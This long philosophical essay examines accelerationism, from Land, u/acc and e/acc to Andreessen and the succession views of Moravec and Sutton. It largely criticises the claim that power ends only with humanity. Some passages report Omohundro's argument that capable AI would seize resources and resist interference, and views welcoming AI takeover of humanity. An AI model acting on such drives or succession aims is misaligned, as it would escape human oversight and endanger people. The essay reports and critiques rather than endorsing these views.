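Williams complains that even the radical left only rearranges possibilities it already has. He describes capitalism in itself as an alien form of life that includes humans among its parts. Marx had traced value to human labour and called speculative credit the highest form of madness. Williams instead treats credit, which creates value out of nothing, as the highest form of capital. A politics built on this theory could no longer start from workers' suffering, because that suffering would have no special connection with value.

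Williams then wants to dissolve what he calls "agglomerative masses of power", which range from states, corporations, NGOs and religions down to "discrete humans". On this view, a person is a concentration of power like a state, only smaller. Williams thinks the state holds back capitalism's metabolic rate, and he wants to turn the structures of capitalism against the state. He sums up the resulting politics as "capitalism against the human".

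Although that sounds like a call for extinction, Williams was probably thinking of the end of the self-contained individual, not of the species. He also asks for a new, inhuman form of "subjectivation", meaning a new way for people to become who they are, and wants to recover the communist hope of a new man. His aim differs from that of the argument from power, in which acceleration is a means of ending power. Williams treats masses of power as obstacles to a process he wants to release, and does not say that power relations are wrong.

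Williams seems to have abandoned the position fairly soon. In e-flux in June 2013, he contrasted Deleuze and Guattari, who advised care so that acceleration would not end in total destruction, with Land, who wanted it to be absolute. He describes Land as expecting deregulated capitalism to destroy all stratification within society. This is close to the hope that markets and machines will eventually do away with rank, but Williams presents it as Land's view rather than his own.

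Some younger writers connected u/acc more directly with oppression. Rowan and Frugé (2019), in *Excerpts from “Our Problems with Leftism”*, which the digital art organisation Rhizome published for an event, describe sexism, racism and homophobia as "relational hierarchies" rooted in the division of labour. They want liberation from capitalism but do not ask for liberation from humanity. They also note that women were treated as inferior before anyone produced goods for a market, and that childbirth left them vulnerable to control. If hierarchy is older than capitalism, ending capitalism may not end it. A pessimist could conclude that the trouble lies in human beings, though Rowan and Frugé do not.

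n1x (2018), in *Gender Acceleration*, comes closer to it. She describes the trans woman fusing with "technocapital", meaning technology and capital as a single system, and writes of an "alien and inhuman" future. In a passage that the *U/Acc Primer* reproduces, she compares trans women who have to pass as cis women with a machine that has to pass as human in Alan Turing's test of 1950. She adds that Turing, a gay man, devised the test as an outsider. In both cases somebody else decides who counts, and a person who keeps failing such tests may not be sorry to see the category of the human disappear. n1x is describing particular hierarchies, though, and her comparison gives no reason to think that two friends, say, stand in the same relation as an examiner and a candidate.

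### The argument in steps

Someone who wanted to join these pieces together could argue as follows:

1. All human relations are power relations.
2. Power relations ought to end.
3. They can end only if humanity is overcome.
4. Accelerating technology will overcome humanity.
5. So people should accelerate technology.

The conclusion does not follow from the first four steps alone. House fires ought to end, and they would end if nobody lived in houses, but few people would give up houses to prevent fires. Someone who accepts the four steps still has to show that power is bad enough to justify losing everything else that would disappear with humanity, such as music, science and affection.

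The argument is also a poor fit for u/acc, because it makes acceleration conditional. If faster technology gave rulers more control over everyone else, a person who wanted power to end would have to oppose acceleration. An unconditional accelerationist's position, by definition, does not depend on the results of acceleration.

### What Nietzsche and Foucault thought about power

The idea that power runs through every relation owes much to Friedrich Nietzsche. In *The Gay Science* (1882) he suggests that people exercise power over others by helping them as well as by hurting them, and that they prefer to help those who already depend on them. A landlord who forgives a month's rent, for example, gains the tenant's gratitude and reminds them both that the tenant depends on the landlord. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) Nietzsche extends the idea to all life and supposes that a living thing wants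 above all to discharge its strength, which he calls the will to power. Scholars disagree about whether he meant this as a theory of the universe or only of psychology.

Nietzsche observed people closely but offered no way to test the idea, and he allowed an exception to it. In the same part of *The Gay Science*, he describes love as a desire to possess somebody. But he says two people sometimes stop craving possession of each other and share a longing for an ideal above them both, and he calls this friendship.

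Nietzsche would have rejected the claim that power ought to end. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he mocks people who look forward to a society without exploitation, saying they sound as if they were promising to invent a life without organic functions. The prophet in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* teaches that man is something to overcome, but he hopes for someone stronger and more creative than man, and does not suggest that strength will then cease to matter.

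The French philosopher Michel Foucault gave the more careful account in *The Subject and Power* (1982). He argued that to exercise power is to act on other people's actions, by making some of the things they might do easier or harder. A shop does this by putting sweets beside the till, and a judge does it by passing a suspended sentence. Foucault concluded that power presupposes freedom, since there is no point in influencing someone who has no choice. He thought that a master has only a physical hold on a slave in chains, and that the relation becomes one of power when the slave can move about and perhaps escape.

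Foucault also distinguished power from communication and from people's work together on physical objects. All three occur in a school, where teachers explain things, pupils learn to handle materials, and a timetable and a system of marks regulate everyone's behavior. A relation can therefore involve power and other things too. Much of the premise's force comes from confusing the fairly modest claim that all human relations involve power with the claim that they are power relations. The second claim purports to reveal what friendship and parenthood really are, and Foucault's analysis does not support it.

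In a January 1984 interview, Foucault distinguished power from domination. He thought that power is always present between people, in conversation and love affairs as well as in institutions, but that it usually shifts back and forth. Domination occurs when the relation becomes fixed and one party can hardly change it. His example was marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take money from him or refuse him sex, but none of this changed the relation between them. He saw nothing wrong with a teacher telling her pupils what to do when she knows more than they do, as long as she does not subject them to arbitrary authority.

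Foucault writes in the 1982 essay that a society without power relations can only be an abstraction, but that this does not make any particular arrangement necessary. In the interview, he explained that the sensible aim is to find laws and habits that keep domination as low as possible. An accelerationist who borrows Foucault's view that power is everywhere draws the opposite lesson from it.

At the end of *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault also imagines that man might vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. The theorist Simon O'Sullivan, in an essay that the *U/Acc Primer* quotes, uses this image to describe Land's wish to do away with the human subject. But Foucault was writing about the concept of "man", which could disappear without people dying out. He thought that European scholars had begun to organise their knowledge around this concept only at about the end of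 the eighteenth century, and that they might organise it differently in future.

### Influence or domination?

Foucault's distinction raises a problem for the first two steps. Whether all human relations are power relations and whether power ought to end both depend on what "power" means.

| What "power" means | Are all human relations power relations? | Ought they all to end? |
|---|---|---|
| Any influence on what another person can or will do | Very probably | No, since this would include advice, teaching and friendship |
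| Fixed, one-sided control that the weaker party cannot reverse or leave | Only if the evidence shows it, and there seem to be many exceptions | There is a strong case that they should |

A woman who persuades her brother to see a doctor about a cough exercises power in the broad sense, because she changes what he does. If the cough turns out to be pneumonia, he will be glad she did. Nobody has a reason to abolish relations of this kind. An employer who keeps a maid's passport and locks the door at night exercises power in the narrow sense. That relation ought to end, but most people have never been in one like it. If an argument uses the broad sense to show that power is everywhere and the narrow sense to show that it is bad, it has not shown that any one kind of power is both everywhere and bad.

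A defender could look for a meaning in between, such as the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the chance of getting one's own way even against resistance. This definition leaves out the sister's advice, since her brother was willing to listen. But it still covers a friend who takes away a drunk man's car keys, which most people would want her to do. It also makes the first step less certain, because some acquaintances have never tried to overcome each other's resistance and would probably fail if they did.

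Another possibility is to count the mere capacity to do harm as power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes with him, because the master could do so whenever he liked. The absence of cruelty therefore does not rule out domination. But the capacity to do harm does not make every relation one of one-sided control, because people usually pose a danger to each other. Almost anybody can hurt almost anybody else, and Hobbes thought that even the weakest man could kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others.

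### Three bodies of evidence

If the premise means that all human relations involve domination, it is an empirical claim, and a single relation without domination would refute it. Anthropologists and psychologists have not set out to test it in this form, but some have studied people who resist hierarchy or appear to live without it.

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed published descriptions of 48 small societies to learn why nobody in them managed to rule the rest. A common explanation was that people who own little and move often have little to fight over. Boehm found that they also acted to stop others from dominating them. When a man became bossy, others criticised him, laughed at him or ignored his orders. If that failed, they might abandon him, and in some groups they killed him.

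Richard Lee found a mild form of this among the !Kung of the Kalahari in the 1960s. He bought an enormous ox for their Christmas feast, and for days people told him it was a bag of bones. They eventually explained that they insulted every large kill. A young man who brings in a lot of meat may start to think of himself as a chief, so they call the meat worthless to keep him gentle.

Boehm called the arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the many keep down the few who would like to rule. He partly supports the premise, since he found that even equality depends on people putting pressure on each other, and he believed that humans inherit a tendency to dominate. But the pressure he described is seldom one-sided for long. A man whose neighbours mock him for boasting can help mock somebody else the following week, so the relation fails the test of being fixed.

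Boehm's survey cannot settle what is true of all societies. He relied on fieldwork others had done for their own purposes, and he chose societies for which there was useful information. Even a random sample of 48 societies could miss exceptions. If 6 per cent of all societies had no domination whatever, such a sample would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05). A society also contains thousands of separate relations, and a label such as "egalitarian" does not describe each of them. In many of the groups Boehm surveyed, equality held mainly among adult men, while parents had authority over children and husbands sometimes had authority over wives.

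Later researchers have questioned other parts of Boehm's account. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten argued in 1994 that he overstated the group's unity, because equality can result from individuals each refusing to let anyone get the better of them, without a coalition of the whole community. In *Human Social Organization During the Late Pleistocene* (2022), Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki challenged the wider belief that small egalitarian bands were the normal human condition before farming, citing foragers who settled near rich fisheries and developed ranks, large communities and sometimes slavery. Both criticisms make equality look less natural or less secure than Boehm thought, though neither shows that it never existed.

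The anthropologist Alan Fiske approached the matter through the rules people use to deal with each other. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality* (1992), drawing on his fieldwork among the Moose people of Burkina Faso and on a wide reading of other studies, he proposed that people everywhere combine four models. The differences between them are easy to see at a meal:

- In communal sharing, everyone eats from the pot and nobody counts.
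- In authority ranking, the elders are served first and get the best pieces.
- In equality matching, each person has the same amount, or the guests take turns to cook.
- In market pricing, each person pays for what they ordered.

Among Fiske's relational models, only authority ranking has a superior and an inferior built into it, and he distinguished even this from plain coercion. Subordinates usually see the ranking as legitimate, and superiors owe them protection in return.

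Fiske tested part of the theory with Nick Haslam and Susan Fiske in a 1991 study of everyday mistakes. They asked people about times when they had called somebody by the wrong name or otherwise confused one person with another. People tended to mix up those with whom they had the same kind of relation. Because people don't make these mistakes on purpose, the result suggests that the four models have some basis in how people think about each other, and that people do not think of everyone they know in terms of rank.

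But Fiske classified the models that people use and did not measure who gets their way. A family may share its food without counting and still let the grandfather decide whom everyone marries. *Virtuous Violence*, Fiske's later book with Tage Rai, argues that people use violence to create and protect relations of all four kinds, including communal ones. His theory is therefore good evidence against the idea that people understand every relation as a contest over rank, but weaker evidence that any given relation is free of domination.

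The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills did experiments on something similar. They distinguished exchange relationships, in which people give a benefit because they have received one or expect one in return, from communal relationships, in which they give it because the other person needs it. In a 1979 experiment, unmarried male students worked on a word puzzle while an attractive woman seemed to be working on a similar one elsewhere. Some of the men heard that she was new to the university and keen to meet people, which made a friendship or romance seem possible. The others heard that her husband was coming to collect her.

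Each man had a chance to help the woman with her puzzle. She then thanked him, and in some cases also gave him one of her points in return. Men who thought she was married liked her more if she repaid them, but men who hoped to get to know her liked her less, presumably because prompt repayment is how people treat strangers.

A cynic could say that the single men were after something more valuable than a point. That would be a fair criticism of this experiment, which lasted less than an afternoon and involved people who had never met. It applies less well to a study that Clark, Mills and David Corcoran published in 1989 with real pairs of friends. Each person could check a light while the partner worked in another room. Friends checked it more often than strangers did when it signalled that the partner needed help, but less often when it signalled that the partner had made a large contribution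 to a joint task with a reward.

These are small laboratory studies of American students, and watching a light is very different from nursing a parent for ten years. Clark and Mills also did not measure power. But they did show that people sometimes stop keeping track of who owes what, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every kindness is a disguised bid for advantage.

### Can care and equality hide power?

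Defenders of the premise can reply that people who have power over others often prefer not to call it power, and that the others may not notice it. The American feminist Jo Freeman described such a case in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which she wrote in the early 1970s after several years in the women's movement. Her fellow activists had refused to appoint leaders because they wanted everyone to be equal. In practice, circles of friends made the decisions over the telephone. Members outside these circles could not vote against them because there was officially nothing to vote on.

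Care can work in the same way. A son who pays his mother's bills may come to decide where she lives, and she may feel too indebted to object. Clark and Mills would call this a communal relationship because he gives according to her needs, but he now also decides what she needs.

Steven Lukes made the most influential argument that power can be hidden, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the most effective way to control people is to shape what they want, so that no conflict arises. A researcher who looks only for open disagreements will find none, and may wrongly conclude that everyone is content.

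Together, these warnings weaken any simple appeal to happy families or leaderless bands, but they don't establish that every relation conceals domination. Freeman could describe the informal elites in her movement because they left traces. Some women heard about decisions before others did, and some could not get a subject discussed. A researcher can look for similar traces in other groups by recording who gives way in disagreements, who controls the money and what happens to a member who leaves. Only some groups will turn out to have a hidden ruler. If a defender of the premise insists that power must be especially well hidden in a relation with no such traces, then no observation could count for or against the premise.

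In the second edition of his book, in 2005, Lukes gave up the assumption that the argument needs. He said he had been mistaken to define power as affecting people against their interests. He now thought that domination is only one kind of power, and that a person can also use power to advance what others want or need.

### Ending domination without ending humanity

If power means influence, it will probably last as long as people do. Two people who share a kitchen each affect what the other can do, however considerate they are. But if power means domination, the claim that it can end only with humanity needs much more support, because particular kinds of domination have already ended or become much weaker.

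Foucault gives marriage as an example. In England, a full divorce required a private Act of Parliament until 1857, and only four women ever obtained one. Under the common law, a wife's earnings belonged to her husband. In 1882 Parliament allowed married women to own property on the same terms as single women, and over the next century or so it made divorce available to ordinary people of both sexes. English husbands and wives still influence each other, but either can now leave the marriage.

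The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers studied the effects of this freedom in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006). American states began letting one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent at different dates, so they could compare states that had changed the law with those that had not yet done so. After the change, suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 per cent and domestic violence by roughly 30 per cent. The states did not adopt the law at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. Still, one would expect such a fall if a credible threat to leave made violent spouses more careful, even in marriages that continued.

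A pessimist may answer that new forms of domination replace the old ones, as has often happened. Fisher, in an essay that the *U/Acc Primer* quotes, called capitalism a failed escape from feudalism because it broke up the old ranks and then rebuilt them as classes. This partly supports the pessimist's account of history. Fisher also thought that capitalism obstructed any further escape, which counts against the hope that faster capitalism, left to itself, will get rid of rank. But even a long record of replacement would not show that the total amount of domination never changes.

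### Would humanity's successors have power relations?

The remaining hope is that humanity's successors, by which accelerationists usually mean intelligent machines, will be free of power relations. Whether accelerating technology would produce such machines is a separate question, and this section assumes for now that it would.

The definition of power does not refer to human beings, so it can also apply to their successors. A power relation requires two parties who can each affect what the other can do, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible power relations among *n* parties. Two successors could have one such relation, ten could have 45, and a million could have about 500 billion. The number is zero only if there is one successor or none.

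Suppose one successor wants to cover the Sahara with solar panels to run computers that search for prime numbers, while another wants the same sunlight to power telescopes. Whatever one takes, the other must do without. They may fight, bargain or divide the desert, but each will be acting on the other's options, which is what Foucault means by power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and protect themselves from interference. His argument is theoretical and concerns capable systems that pursue goals, so it may not hold for every design. If it is even partly right, some successors would end up dominating others, and Garton's objection to a patchwork of tiny competing states would also apply to the successors.

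Successors with identical aims might avoid domination, since neither would want to do anything the other would resist. They would still influence each other, for example if one knew a storm was coming and told the other to shut down its panels. But if shared aims are enough to remove domination, the remedy is agreement, which humans can sometimes reach too.

A single successor would have nobody left to dominate. Permanent rule by one system is a danger in its own right, and it would be total domination for as long as any people remained under it. Even setting this aside, it would be strange to call the result liberation, since the only survivor of a plague would also have no power relations, and nobody would say the plague had freed her.

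One difficulty with ending power by removing people is that nobody would be left to benefit. Releasing a prisoner makes that person better off, whereas a prisoner's death ends the imprisonment without freeing anyone. The removal itself might well involve power of the worst kind. If machines displaced humanity against its will, they would be exercising control that people could neither reverse nor escape.

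A defender could avoid that last problem by imagining that people gradually merge with machines by choice. This would be less objectionable, but the merged beings would presumably talk, trade and disagree with each other, so they would still have power relations.

Another defence is to deny that anyone has to benefit. The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that the absence of pain is good even when there is nobody to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. A defender might similarly say that a world without domination is better even if it is empty. Many philosophers reject Benatar's asymmetry. Benatar himself uses it to argue against having children, and he holds that a life may be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. His argument also concerns suffering rather than power, and it provides no particular reason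 to accelerate technology. People could end the human race by having no children, which, unlike the machines in the example, would leave nobody to compete for the desert.

U/acc writers have another reason to be wary of the whole argument. In the *U/Acc Primer*, Colquhoun endorses the blogger Jehu's view that the modern state is indifferent to both workers and owners because it acts as the capitalist itself. Colquhoun takes this to mean that the state and capital together form a machine. If that is right, much of the world's power does not lie in relations between people. If acceleration removed humans, this machine would remain, with nobody able to resist it.

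## How it differs from other arguments for rapid technological progress

In the early 1990s, Nick Land began writing about a machine that uses people and has no need to keep them. Much like Land, many people in the technology business now advise building faster and keeping governments out of the way, but their reasons often contradict his. Someone who wants faster AI because it might cure her father's cancer would change her mind if she learned that it was likely to kill him, but this would give Land no reason to change his position.

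### Capital as an intelligence

Land's mid-1990s essay *Meltdown* describes what happens as markets "learn to manufacture intelligence". It is written like a cyberpunk novel, but its economic idea is fairly simple. A firm buys a machine when it costs less than the workers it replaces. The savings help pay for better machines, and competitors have to do the same or close. For a long time machines mostly replaced physical labor. When they start to replace thought, including the thought that goes into designing machines, this cycle depends less and less on people. Land writes that capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of underdevelopment", and he calls man "a problem, drag" for it to overcome.

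Land also makes the stranger claim that capital is itself an artificial intelligence assembling itself. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, quotes a 1993 essay in which Land calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future". Infobae's *Nick Land, filósofo inglés* (2026) compares humanity to scaffolding that holds up a structure until it can stand by itself. Land takes seriously the idea that the future can affect the past. He told Monica Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (2025), that much of what he has written "feels like it came from the future".

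The scaffolding metaphor doesn't require time travel, but builders put up scaffolding because they have a plan, and Land gives no evidence that capital has one. A market responds to prices, which depend on what buyers want, and nearly all final buyers are still people. Land's argument requires machines to trade with each other, without a human as the final customer. That may be possible, but he asserts it without argument.

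The essay's most famous line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Just before it, Land lists a series of dates: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011 … Each gap is half the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one. If the series continues, the gaps add up to 512 years (256 + 128 + 64 + …), so the dates approach 2012 but never pass it. This failed as a forecast, though Land may have meant it as fiction.

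It is also unclear what Land thought would happen to people. In *Meltdown*, workers turn into cyborgs and teenagers tinker with their own DNA, which suggests that "human" could mean a way of life. Vincent Lê's Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026) reads Land more literally and calls his thought an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". Lê believes Land always wanted to puncture human narcissism and changed his mind only about the means. Around 1988 Land hoped a revolt against capitalism would do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism's own technology would do it better.

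Land still promises people nothing. In a podcast interview that d'Ancona reports, Land took up Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves, and compared these drives to Nietzsche's will to power. Many people who fear AI rely on the same argument, but unlike Land, they think it describes a disaster.

The u/acc writers took the idea of a runaway process from Land, but Berger's case does not depend on Land's claim about capital's intelligence. Feedback and complexity could prevent a government from controlling the process even if capital had no intelligence.

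### The thermodynamics of e/acc

Two Twitter users who called themselves Beff Jezos and bayeslord started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The podcast Bankless introduced Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic. He therefore has a financial interest in the progress he recommends, which is a reason to check his argument carefully.

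The founders set it out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), roughly as follows:

1. When energy flows through matter, as sunlight does through the Earth's surface, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and gives off more waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things capture energy and copy themselves, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
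3. Intelligence is a faster version, because an animal that learns can find new food within its own lifetime.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms. Capitalism moves resources towards the more useful ones, so it is a form of intelligence too.
5. Nobody can control this system from above, because officials see too little of it, use crude models and suppress the variety it needs to adapt.
6. People should therefore help it along and follow the "will of the universe".

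A footnote to the fourth step credits Land, and the fifth resembles Berger's case against planners. But Verdon and bayeslord want a particular result, a larger and more intelligent civilisation.

The first step rests on genuine physics but stretches it. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks derived a formula that compares a process with the same process run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

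Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces, roughly a measure of how widely it spreads energy, and k is a constant of nature. A process that produces an entropy of 10k is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. A glass that falls off a shelf and shatters produces vastly more entropy than that, which is why nobody has seen the pieces jump back up and form a glass.

The formula does not compare the glass that falls with the glass that stays where it is. Falling would produce more entropy, yet most glasses stay on their shelves for years. Which of two futures is more likely also depends on how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another. England included this factor in his analysis, but the *Notes* omit it when they claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures with more entropy.

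Thermodynamics also gives the direction of a change but not its speed. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. This is a serious omission in an argument about acceleration, which has to account for speed.

Verdon and bayeslord support their fifth step with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. If half the bacteria in a dish leave ten descendants each and the other half leave twelve, and the difference is heritable, the second kind spreads and the average rises. If they all leave eleven, selection can't raise the average. This is a good reason to let firms try different things. But fitness here means reproductive success, and when resistant bacteria spread through a hospital, their average fitness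 rises while the patients get worse.

The last step has the largest gap, because a physical tendency does not show what is good. A reader of the *Notes* made this point in a comment about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. His chemistry may be right, but nobody would think he had given a reason to let her die.

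Verdon and bayeslord partly hide the gap by changing a word. At the start of the *Notes*, matter turns free energy into entropy, but in the later discussion of the will of the universe, civilisations turn free energy into "utility". A forest fire produces entropy very well, and can release in an afternoon energy that the trees took a century to store. Verdon would presumably reply that a fire builds nothing. That is sensible, but it means he values what civilisation builds, and he did not get that value from thermodynamics.

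A contributor to *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?* imagines a bolder defence, in which entropy really is the goal of the universe and humans strayed from it when they began to care about love and friendship. This would make the argument consistent, but few people would then want to follow it.

The founders care about consciousness. They have "no particular allegiance" to biology and expect minds to move into other materials to reach the stars. They dismiss the worry that intelligent machines might feel nothing, because they think conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical reading of the movement, identifies this as a central point of disagreement. The evidence so far does not favor Verdon's view, since chess programs beat every human player and hardly anyone believes they feel anything.

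Many supporters probably never adopted the argument from physics. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes an anonymous supporter who tells people to "just build", whether a family, a start-up or a spaceship, and to do it for those who come next. This reason for progress is much more familiar because it concerns people.

### "It serves us"

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and runs a large venture capital firm, gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and lists Land among his "patron saints", along with both founders of e/acc, but he reverses Land's conclusion. Land had called mankind the machine's host, "not its master", while Andreessen writes that the machine "serves us" and that people will always be "the masters of technology".

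His machine works through prices. Technology makes goods cheaper, so buyers have money left to spend on other things, which somebody has to make. He thinks this process need never stop because human wants are endless. He hopes the world's population will grow to 50 billion or more, which suggests that he doesn't regard people as temporary.

Andreessen's strongest evidence is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. Because the rest goes to everyone else, Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But Nordhaus estimated how the gains from American innovation were divided, and did not subtract harm to third parties. Leaded petrol, for example, made drivers' engines run more smoothly but also exposed their children to lead, and the ratio leaves out that harm.

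His claim about jobs is weaker. He says that comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why countries gain from trade, guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. But suppose an AI system can do a translator's daily work for £2. Nobody will then pay her much more than £2 a day to translate. She may still find something worth selling, as Ricardo's theory predicts, but the theory doesn't guarantee that her wages will cover the rent.

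Andreessen, citing Hayek, rejects central planning for much the same reason as Berger. But he defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, so he believes people can at least speed it up. The u/acc writers' antipraxis, their refusal of collective programmes to direct history, would make little sense to him.

### What delay can cost

Andreessen also writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The accusation is exaggerated, but the argument behind it is the best argument for speed. If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year, delaying it by a year means about 100,000 people die who could have been saved. These people are hard to identify, so regulators seldom hear from their families.

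Technology and economic growth have done a great deal of good. The share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty until 2025, fell from about 38 per cent in 1990 to about 9 per cent in 2022. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed almost nobody since 1977. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His company sells AI, and nobody has yet seen progress on that scale, but even a small part of it would greatly help people who are ill now.

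The first malaria vaccine shows how hard it can be to judge a delay. European regulators gave it a favourable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend it for wide use until 2021. The main trial had recorded more meningitis among vaccinated children, and more deaths among vaccinated girls, so the WHO wanted pilot programmes to test the vaccine in ordinary use first. The pilots did not confirm either danger, and deaths among eligible children fell by about 13 per cent. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them small children, so in hindsight the delay led to avoidable deaths, but nobody could be sure of that in 2015.

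Caution has also saved lives. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an American drug reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until the company sent better evidence of its safety. In other countries the drug caused malformations in more than 10,000 babies. Anyone who counts the deaths that delay causes must also count the injuries it prevents, so the welfare case supports speed only when speed does more good than harm.

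Progress often stalls for reasons other than a lack of invention. Edward Jenner introduced the smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived for another 180 years. It disappeared after the WHO organised a worldwide campaign in which governments sent vaccinators from village to village. Andreessen rightly counts vaccines among the triumphs of technology, but eradicating smallpox also took the kind of collective programme that accelerationists tend to think hopeless.

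### Machines as heirs

A few prominent computer scientists accept that machines may replace people and regard this as a success. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected them to work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes, as children do, while humanity faded away. He also imagined that people could join them through surgery in which a robot replaces the brain with a computer program, one thin layer at a time. The patient can press a button to check that each new layer feels the same as the old one.

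Moravec did not trust the market to make the handover gentle, and he believed people should guide it, at least for a time. In *Robot* (1999) he observed that species seldom survive contact with superior competitors, and gave the example of South America's marsupials, many of which died out after a land bridge let in animals from the north. He wanted people to pass laws that would keep the robot companies cooperative, and to live comfortably on taxes from those companies for as long as possible.

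Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for succession and not resist it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single body speaks for humanity or can decide its course, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that either AI or augmented humans will take over.

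Sutton's first premise is close to Berger's. His last is open to doubt because the cleverest people in a country rarely run it, although the gap between humans and a superintelligence could be much wider than any gap among humans. Even if all four premises are true, they show only what will happen. Sutton welcomes it for a separate reason, which is that people can take pride in such machines as their offspring.

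The comparison with children is less comforting than it sounds. Parents are usually glad when their children surpass them, but they do not have to die for it to happen, and few would be proud of a child who killed them for an inheritance. It also matters what the heirs are like. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who promotes the phrase "worthy successor", uses it to mean an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Someone who shares that hope might well want to go slowly, because an unworthy successor could be impossible to replace.

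The view that technologists exist to bring about humanity's successors may have spread. In *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025), an Irish Times columnist recalls that few people held it in 2014 and 2015. The columnist cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says it is now very common in his circles, though this is one man's impression. The columnist equates this view with e/acc, which is too simple, since Andreessen's followers want machines that work for people.

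### Land's new audience

In October 2025 the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson devoted much of an episode to Land, with a guest who claimed that people were building the demons of the Book of Revelation with AI. Land debated the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin the same month. Spike's *Nick Land November* lists articles in Compact, Tablet and the Financial Times from around this time, and raises the question of why he was suddenly getting so much attention. The attention continued into 2026. The Paris End (2026) describes the Melbourne launch of Lê's book on Land, most of which Lê had written in 2017 and 2018.

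There is little evidence that Land is the secret philosopher of Silicon Valley, as journalists often present him. Andreessen includes him in a list of patron saints, but the list also includes Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in a novel. Land told Compact that his ideas had not passed into Silicon Valley and that the influence ran "completely the other way". He also told Sobchak that acceleration "isn't progress" and that people can only cooperate with the process because they cannot command it, views that would not help a firm sell AI as a benefit.

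The optimists meanwhile went into politics. According to Lê, technology figures close to e/acc gave money and support to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX to spend up to $500 billion on AI by 2029, and offered to use emergency declarations to speed it up. Lê calls it a joint venture with the government, although the companies were to raise the money. Later that year Andreessen's firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation of AI. On New Year's Day 2026 the firm reissued the podcast *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

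People who spend $100 million on elections usually think politics can affect the outcome, and several critics concluded that this is true of the whole industry. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) calls AI development a coercive political project that a small group of companies and the state carry out together. The columnist at Spike agrees with Land that no individual can control capital, but blames the present course on policy failures.

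The Chinese legal scholar Zheng Ge made a broader charge in an August 2026 interview, Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘*. He argued that accelerationists, neoreactionaries and effective altruists disagree in public but all see technology as an independent force and politics as an obstacle to it. This describes Land well and Andreessen in part, since Andreessen dislikes regulation but insists that people are in charge. It describes effective altruists poorly, because many of them want governments to slow AI down.

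### What could prove each argument wrong

| Argument for speed | Who or what benefits | Must humans survive? | Can anyone steer? | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land's view of capital | Capital, as an emerging intelligence | No | No, people can only go along with it | The process stops, or people contain it |
| U/acc | Nobody in particular | The writers do not require it | No collective can for long | No result for people would; lasting collective control would refute the forecast |
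| Verdon's e/acc | Intelligent civilisation, in any material | No, if conscious minds continue | Not from above, but people can speed it up | Stagnation, or a universe without consciousness |
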